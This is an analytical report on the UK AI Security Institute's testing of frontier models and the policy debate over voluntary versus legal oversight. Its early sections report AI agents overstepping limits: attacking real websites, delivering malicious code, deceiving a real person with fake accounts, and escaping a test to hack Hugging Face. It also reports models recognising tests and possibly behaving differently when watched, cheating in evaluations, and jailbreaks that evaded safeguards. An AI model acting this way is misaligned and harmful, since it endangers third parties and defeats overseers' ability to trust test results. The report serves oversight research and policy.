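A model may behave worse than it would in real life if it recognises that it is in a simulation, because there is nobody to harm, and better if it recognises a test of its conduct. AISI searched the models' written reasoning for signs of both.

GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were made up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in fewer than 10%. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have caused some of Astra's misconduct. The attacks broke its instructions even if it believed the responses were fake, but the 32% figure does not reliably predict what Astra would do on the real internet.

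Anthropic's models raise the opposite concern. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models attacked far less but suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had improved the models' behaviour or the models had become better at spotting the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

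OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's release. It wrote that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should weigh that lack of failures alongside the findings on test awareness.

Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real, and Mythos 5 showed such signs in July while targeting a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when a model has written that nothing around it is real. That is sensible, because a model that attacks whenever it concludes that its target is fake will attack a real target when it is mistaken.

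### The tester's fault or the model's?

AISI bears much of the blame for the incident. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* described the incident as a sign of lax safeguards in agent testing generally.

AISI had good reason to expect trouble when it started a test on 25 July. Four days earlier, it had published its findings on cheating, and OpenAI had disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared to its own. The test gave agents open internet access, with no live monitoring and no rule about how they could use the connection. AISI admitted that it had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to conclude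 that the task had no solution within the rules.

AISI is right that the public cannot buy the models in the form it tested, but this is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, and iTnews points out that, like AISI, they receive it without the filters built into Fable 5, the version for general use. Those organisations could therefore see similar behaviour if they gave the model a hard task and an open connection.

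There is also strong evidence that the model itself was at fault. The other five models did nothing out of bounds in 44 runs, although each had only a few attempts. Mythos 5 misbehaved even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. When AISI later put eight models through the same simulated scenarios, their rates of misbehaviour ranged from zero to 60%, a spread that the testers' precautions cannot explain. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

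Other testers had comparable incidents. Anthropic found four in its own records, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test that Irregular ran, because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. The models' behavior in those cases was more excusable, since the testers had told them they had no internet access and a configuration error had connected them anyway. AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, and Mythos 5 found a real person through it.

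Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power. That is hard to believe of AISI, because it has nothing to sell and had to admit serious mistakes.

The model's conduct led to the attack, and poor precautions let the attack reach real people. The evidence is mixed on whether only a test this realistic could have exposed the problem, as a defender of AISI might argue. AISI found the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release, using simulated scenarios that didn't connect the model to anything. But the researchers based those scenarios on real incidents, including their own, and the results are in doubt because Astra often remarked on made-up responses. The July events proved that a leading model would try to deceive a real person to finish a task, which no simulation could prove. AISI learned this by accident and put a stranger at risk,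 so it isn't a reason to run such tests on the open internet again.

So far, AISI and Anthropic, whose model was involved, have done most of the investigation into AISI's mistake. In August AISI announced that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and by 23 October it was sharing the records with METR. The review could show whether AISI's new precautions are good enough, which neither October study was designed to test.

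## How other governments observed and copied the institute

The New York Times called AISI's work a blueprint for other governments and pointed to similar institutes in seven countries. A government can copy AISI by setting up a similar body, by using AISI's software and test methods, or by adopting the same arrangement with AI companies, which voluntarily share their models with officials who cannot stop a release. It can do any one of these without the others. The European Union, for instance, has an office that can test models, but it also has a law to enforce.

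Similar institutes can appear without copying, because several governments noticed the same risks at about the same time. AISI's earlier start therefore does not prove its influence. Better evidence would be that officials consulted AISI before they decided, or that they chose an unusual feature AISI already had.

### Australia

The profile's best example is Australia, which Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, visited in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, who runs a technology programme at the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, helped organise the visit. She told The New York Times that AISI had become a template for others.

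The Australian government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025. According to AI Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*, it would monitor and evaluate new AI technologies, share information about their risks, and work directly with regulators. The government expected it to start work in early 2026.

The profile, published on 24 May 2026, says the Australian institute had opened that year. A day later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established". Both could be true if some staff had started work while the government was still hiring others. Either way, the institute was too new to show whether the British approach works in another country.

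Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, signed the memorandum in Canberra on 25 May. The two institutes agreed to share information on what new models can do and how best to test them, to carry out joint research, and to support the international network of such institutes. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges, and it emphasises cyberattacks more than the Australian summary does.

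Neither summary mentions sharing models, which AISI's 2024 agreement with its American counterpart included. Australia is therefore getting British expertise, and possibly British staff, but no promise of early access to models.

AISI probably had more influence on how Australia set up its institute than on whether it did so. The New York Times did not give the month of Leung's visit, so ministers may already have decided to create the institute by then. Australia had also agreed in May 2024, with nine other countries and the EU, to form a network of AI safety institutes, so the idea was on its agenda before Leung arrived. And it chose the name "Safety Institute" nine months after the British had dropped it.

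### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that 10 other countries have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help. That figure seems too high. They cite the British announcement of the May 2024 network, which Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU agreed to join, according to the online encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. That makes ten without Britain, but the EU is not a country, and some of the ten had only agreed to join a network. Australia, for example, announced its institute 18 months later.

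The New York Times counted Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States. It left out South Korea, which has had an institute since 2024. The table covers the main bodies except Australia's.

| Place | Body | Founded | Budget or staff, where known | Power over AI companies | Tests models before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed | November 2023 | About $10 million for 2026 | None | Yes, by agreement with companies |
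| EU | AI Office | Early 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, under the AI Act | It can evaluate models, but companies need no approval to release them |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Not known | None | Not known |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, in an existing university centre | May 2024 | S$50 million for the centre, granted in 2022 | None | Not known |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None | Not known |
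| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute | November 2024 | Not known | None | Not known |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of existing public bodies | January 2025 | Not known | None | Not known |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions | January 2025 | Not known | None | Not known |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations | February 2025 | Not known | None | Not known, though the internet regulator reviews many public chatbots before launch |

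The last column has many gaps because institutes rarely describe their access to models in public. In April 2026, AISI had Claude Mythos Preview, but none of the other institutes outside the United States did, so founding an institute had not given them the access that makes AISI unusual.

Most of these governments also lacked AISI's most distinctive feature, a large research team employed directly by a ministry. France, India and China linked existing organisations, while Singapore and South Korea placed their institutes inside established research centres. Canada's budget is C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of AISI's average. A small institute can do useful work, especially if it specialises, but it would struggle to build its own cyber ranges or keep a red team attacking one company's safeguards for months.

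Some evidence suggests that Britain helped France and Canada set up their institutes. AISI announced a partnership with Inria, the French national computing research institute, in February 2024, eleven months before France launched INESIA with Inria as a member. By May 2024 it had also announced a partnership with Canada's institute, which opened that November. Officials in both countries could have learned from AISI while they were still deciding what to build.

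Like AISI, the EU's AI Office employs technical staff who can evaluate models, but its relationship with companies is based on law. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before AISI existed.

### Software and joint tests

The clearest copying involves Inspect, AISI's free testing software, because two governments might independently decide to found an institute but would not independently write the same program.

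An evaluator using Inspect supplies a set of tasks, the instructions and tools the model may use, and a scoring method. The program runs the model on each task and records what happened. It can handle long conversations and use another AI model to mark the answers. Because the tasks are separate from the model, an institute in Tokyo could run a test written in London on a different model without rebuilding it.

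AISI has kept releasing tools that others can use. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, and in August 2025 it released a toolkit for running agents in sealed environments. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which made public parts of the software behind its own evaluations. A new institute can therefore start testing without spending its first year writing basic tools, which matters a lot with a budget like Canada's.

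Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, some of them in the United States. They do not name the institutes. They argue that Inspect could become the industry standard, which would let AISI continue to shape how others test.

But two institutes can both run Inspect and still use different questions, token limits and prompts, so sharing the software only partly solves the lack of common methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about.

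Institutes that test a model jointly have to agree on which tests to run. AISI and the American institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024.

In July 2025 AISI reported on a larger joint exercise with other members of the international network, this time testing agents. The institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Singapore's institute led the tests on leaks and fraud, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. The institutes used both open and closed models and took the tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to find problems in the testing methods, because an agent's results depend heavily on which tools it has and how testers interpret the long record of its actions.

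Using public tasks made the exercise possible because nobody had to hand over secret questions. It also limits what the exercise can show about how dangerous the models are, since developers may have trained them on the same tasks. Still, the division of labour suggests that AISI was learning from its partners as well as teaching them.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with an agreement at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

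The new name fairly describes what the members do together. They can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking even when they disagree about regulation, as the EU and the United States do. AISI's summaries of the network's recent work mention consensus, best practice and open questions, but nothing that would bind a company or a member. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice in evaluation.

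The countries with institutes are not all the same as those in the network. China and India have institutes but were not among the countries that agreed to form the network in 2024. Germany was one of those countries, but The New York Times did not list it among the countries with an institute like AISI.

Britain and Germany have also agreed to collaborate on developing advanced AI safely and on understanding and managing its risks, in a joint statement that AISI published on 30 June 2026. The statement is a sign of German interest in AISI's work, but it isn't evidence that either government has copied the other.

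### The American counterpart

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the same week Britain launched its own. The American institute was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Because the announcements came so close together, it can hardly be a copy of the British institute, which had not yet done any work. American officials may have learned from the British taskforce that preceded AISI, but that is harder to trace.

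In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two governments had very different reasons for removing the word "safety", although the American change came less than four months after the British one. Peter Kyle wanted AISI to concentrate on national security, while Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes the promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

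CAISI nevertheless kept testing and signed up more companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies it had agreements with to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements provide for evaluations before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

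On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by late October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work still overlaps with AISI's. It concentrates on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons, and it has assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which AISI also tested. Its research blog discusses models that cheat in evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new chemistry test, made with the company Scale, to help government agencies judge a model's risk.

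Two parts of the American center's remit have no British equivalent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks the center with representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It also limits CAISSI to leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. AISI does both secret and public work, which the Americans have divided between different bodies.

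### The White House plan to test models

In early May The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models. The newspaper later compared them to the British approach in a profile of AISI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) summarised the options, which included a formal government review of new models. Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access without letting it block a release.

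Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) went further than the profile and described the plan as modelled on Britain's approach, with officials checking that new releases met safety standards. But AISI sets no standard that a model must pass, so a formal review would have been stricter than the British approach. First access to new models without the power to block them would have been much closer to it.

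At the time, a White House official dismissed the reports as "speculation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*. Newsday (2026) later reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. On 2 June he signed a milder order. It reduced the requested access to advanced models from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

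The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners".
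4. The government and the developers together choose the partners that get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although Newsday described them as coming before its public release. If a company gave partners a model two months before the public, officials could have it three months before the public. That could be a longer head start than AISI gets, since AISI has no known minimum period.

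The order's process is voluntary, like the British approach, and the order rules out using the process as a basis for compulsory licensing. The two approaches differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the testers reveal. AISI publishes some of its hacking results, while the American benchmarks are secret. The American process also covers only hacking.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised the NSA director's power to set the standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside would have the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, should act as independent assessors, and that NIST should publish the criteria for trusted partners. AISI has a similar weakness because it writes its own tests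 and marks the results, but outsiders can at least criticise the methods it publishes.

The Trump administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A day later, Forlini (2026) wrote that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 9 September, a coalition of advocates urged Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

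The case for British influence on the order is fairly weak. American officials already had their own voluntary testing agreements from 2024, so they didn't need to get the idea from Britain. The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave both governments the same reason to worry about hacking. AISI's published tests of that model may have added to the concern in Washington, but that would not mean the order was modelled on the institute.

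Companies also face more pressure to cooperate with voluntary testing in the United States than in Britain. A company that refuses to cooperate with AISI risks some embarrassment, but if it refuses the American government, it has to consider what else that government could do to it, such as restricting its exports.

### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

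The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The pact was a response to the summer's incidents, so it focuses more on what models do by themselves than on what criminals could do with them.

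On the day of the signing, Trump had said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter later that month.

It met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters story, lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

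The table compares the American arrangements with AISI's.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What they check | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government researchers | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, persuasion and behaviour | Selected results and free software |
| CAISSI | Government researchers | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical risks | Some assessments |
| June 2026 order | The NSA and other agencies | Hacking | No test details, since the benchmarks are classified |
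| September 2026 accord | Company teams, auditors and boards | Internal controls and whether models act as intended | No reported promise to publish audits |

The accord moves away from the British approach. Rishi Sunak argued for AISI on the grounds that companies should not mark their own homework, and an auditor chosen by the company is closer to self-assessment than a government tester is. An auditor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient, as critics have long said of financial auditors.

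Auditors could still see things that AISI can't, because checking a company's internal controls means looking at how its staff use and monitor models, including models it never releases. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators that kind of access in 2026. Whether the accord's auditors get as much will depend on contracts that the companies have not yet announced.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", and its text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". A more immediate problem is that the December timetable requires the companies to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so the first auditors may begin work without an agreed standard.

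## What a test result can lead to

When AISI finds a danger in a model, its staff can report it to the developer, brief ministers and publish the finding. They cannot require a fix or block a release. No act of Parliament gives the institute its own powers, so its testers work with companies by agreement.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI ran the simulations in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to outside projects in 29% of runs. The public learned about the simulations 25 days after the release. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, since AISI had tested it without the filters that block hacking. But OpenAI alone decided whether those filters were good enough, and no British official could have required it to wait.

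### Changes that followed a finding

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. That figure does not measure how many were fixed. The evidence about fixes comes from a few cases in which a specific finding preceded a specific change.

| Finding | What followed | Who confirms it | What outsiders still don't know |
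|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers | OpenAI and AISI | How much longer a break-in takes now |
| A way to hide harmful conversations from Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | Anthropic | Whether the British or the American testers found it |
| A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, 2026 | OpenAI updated the safeguards | OpenAI | Whether the final version works |
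| Mythos Preview's scores on the cyber ranges, April 2026 | Ministers wrote to business leaders | The letter is public | How much AISI's tests added to Anthropic's own warning |
| The Astra models' success on Zero Energy, December 2026 | The NCSC told all organisations that the risk had changed | The warning is public | How many organisations acted on it |

The government's responses are easy to check, but they were only warnings. Repairs by developers matter more, and the public mostly has to trust the developers about those. OpenAI's biological safeguards are the strongest case, because AISI agreed that they had improved. However, AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation for its next test, which gives it a reason to call the partnership a success. Publishing how many hours an expert needed to get past the safeguards before and after the repairs would be more convincing than assurances from either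 organisation.

These cases are also unlikely to be typical. Companies like to announce their repairs, but a finding that a company ignored might never become public, because AISI publishes only part of its results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported postponing a release because of any of these findings.

### The committee's ten gaps

MPs have had doubts about the voluntary arrangement since 2024. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported that year that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

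In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies had to report about such incidents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then opened its own inquiry. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a first hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs they had left over safety concerns. The MPs put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

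The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so much of the pressure for new laws comes from the governing party. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but noted that AISI is not a regulator. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments differ.

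They identified ten gaps in British arrangements. The second column below compares each with what AISI can do today.

| Gap | What AISI can do about it now |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Measure risks, without setting a limit |
| No statutory powers to get access to models | Ask the developer |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Check the claims of companies that cooperate |
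| Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Study these with a company's permission |
| No duty to show evidence of safety before release | Recommend what the evidence should include |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Report its own incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Advise ministers |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | Test open-weight models and warn defenders |
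| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing directly |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing directly |

The committee made recommendations on all ten. The ones on access, verification and halting deployment would change AISI's position most, and they raise different problems.

The simplest power would be a statutory right of access to models, which AISI now has to request. It would mainly affect companies that refuse to cooperate, since the others already share their models. Companies would have to share more for independent verification, because checking a safety claim can require internal data as well as the model. AISI would also need many more staff if it had to verify every developer's claims itself.

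A power to halt deployment requires somebody to decide how much risk is too much. Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The MPs want the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

AISI's results would also have to withstand a legal challenge. If a law barred any model that could finish The Last Ones in more than a third of attempts, AISI's result for Mythos Preview would not show which side of the limit the model was on. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for its true success rate. Even 30 successes in 100 attempts would leave an interval of about 22% to 40%. A law could instead rely on an overall judgement of risk, but companies and officials would then argue about that judgement.

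The committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would give AISI's findings legal weight without letting AISI block anything. If a company did nothing about a flaw that AISI had reported to it, and the flaw later caused harm, a court could take the report as evidence that the company had known. The MPs thought no single approach would be enough, and also suggested targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

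*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published two months earlier by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, adds that Britain has many regulators that deal with some harms from AI, but no single body that coordinates them. AISI therefore has no obvious regulator to pass a finding to. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, and so included bias, which ministers removed from AISI's remit in 2025. It also objected that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations are often less able to find or fix a problem.

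### What the EU can do

The European Union has some of the powers that the MPs found missing in Britain. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand technical access to the model, including its source code.

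If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

One advantage AISI has over the Commission is that it often tests a model and its safeguards before release. It can then help a willing company fix a flaw before customers encounter it. The Commission can force a slow company to act, but companies do not need its approval before a release, so its powers are most useful once a model is on the market.

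The EU is also the best available test of whether a law drives companies away. If developers start to launch models in Britain but not in the EU, the British government's caution will seem justified. The EU's powers were only four months old in early December, so there had been little time for such a pattern to appear. The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models are not evidence either way, because they came from the company and Washington and affected Britain too.

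### The case for goodwill

The government rejected a legal duty less than three weeks after the committee's report. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a country that legislated might lose access to frontier models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* that he thought a legal requirement for independent testing before release would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. Reynolds thought having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. According to The Guardian, officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator.

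The main support for this argument is that companies share much more than the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI versions without safeguards, classifier scores, monitors' reasoning and lists of known weaknesses. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to write one that required daily calls with the testers or a frank account of where its engineers expected problems. If a finding could lead to a ban, company lawyers would want to read every message before it was sent. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after the announcement, and a formal legal process would have had trouble moving that fast.

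The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with companies and others on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. The paper followed Andy Burnham's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

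The programme covers some of the same problems as the committee's report. AISI wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. In *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, Daws (2026) also described the guidance as addressing gaps during training and testing. The MPs and the institute therefore largely agree on what is going wrong inside companies, but disagree in public about whether the remedy should be compulsory. Because AISI is part of the government and depends on the companies' consent, it could hardly have called for a law that ministers did not want.

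Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European law works on the same basis. Britain cannot order an American company to stop training a model, but it can make testing a condition of selling one to British customers. Whether this works depends on how much the company wants those customers. The EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so Reynolds's worry is more serious for Britain than it would be for the EU.

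Recent events support both sides. The refusals that MPs described in 2024 show that voluntary cooperation can fail even when no government interferes. A British access law might have helped then, but it would not have helped in the September access dispute, because the obstacle was a request from the White House. Companies would have less reason to leave over a narrow duty to provide models for testing than over a government power to ban models, because most of the leading developers already provide theirs. Reynolds opposed even the narrow duty, but his case against it is weaker than his case against a British regulator that could stop releases by itself.

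Ministers may also not have settled their own position. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In the first week of December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. A norm need not be a law, so her view is compatible with Reynolds's, but it would be hard to call testing a norm if companies could skip it without consequences.

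### A British testing industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a way to depend less on early access. They think that AISI should help to build a British assurance industry, made up of companies that test AI systems and check developers' claims about them. AISI would contribute through its software and through government purchasing:

1. Companies would build their tests on Inspect, which would lower the cost of entering the market and give them a common way of working.
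2. AISI would help to set the requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, some of which only British firms should do.
3. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that approves testing and certification firms, would certify those that met the requirements.
4. The government would buy from the certified firms, and their certificates would help them to win private customers.

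The plan is attractive because a government can refuse to buy a system without passing a law. A company could then lose a contract over a poor test result, which is a stronger consequence than any AISI finding has now. The plan also does not depend on the US government, because a firm can test the product that a British hospital or power company is about to use.

The economic forecasts are less convincing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the industry has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If the two figures measure the same thing, the industry would have to grow by about 80% a year for five years. The government's fund for new assurance technology is £11 million.

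Private testers would not replace AISI's pre-release work either. A certified firm would see a model when a customer was ready to buy it, which is too late to warn ministers about a new ability. It would also depend on fees from clients, who may prefer a tester that finds few problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that widening AISI's remit would need a political decision, and its technical staff are already stretched. The business committee also hopes that Britain will export AI assurance, but it treats this as an addition to legal powers.

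Another of their proposals fits AISI's existing strengths better. They want it to concentrate on unsolved technical problems, such as verifying what AI developers are doing and tracing which agent took which action. They think AISI could act as an honest broker between the two AI superpowers, since Britain is not one of them. Any international agreement on AI would need a way to check that countries and companies were complying.

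### The letter of 29 November

AISI gave its most prominent warning so far in a four-page letter rather than a test result. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day.

The directors' letter warns that if development continues as it is, AI's capabilities could improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and serious harm could follow. The directors qualify this warning with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Their conclusion gives no date or probability.

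They argue that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months" because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also say that today's safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If AI progress speeds up and progress on safety techniques doesn't, the gap between them will grow.

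The letter relies on figures from the companies for the first part. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The letter also cites an Anthropic figure of 26% for work led by AI.

OpenAI's comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because it leaves out shares, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company. If shares made up half of a researcher's total pay, the agents' usage would be worth about the same as the researchers' full pay, not twice as much. The figure also measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, and an agent can use a lot of computing power on experiments that produce nothing useful. METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving is more direct evidence, though its estimate was also rough. AISI had to use other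 organisations' numbers because companies do not regularly give it information about training.

The institute's own tests are better evidence for the second part, the directors' statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. After the October simulations, for example, AISI's researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 or had only recognised the test. Regulators would face the same uncertainty if they had to approve such a model.

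The letter's claim about safety techniques is well supported, and its claim about the pace of progress is plausible but based on indirect measures. The two combined can fairly be described as "highly uncertain".

### Burnham's response and the G20

Burnham read out the conclusion, including its uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he went further than the conclusion, saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and left out the directors' qualification.

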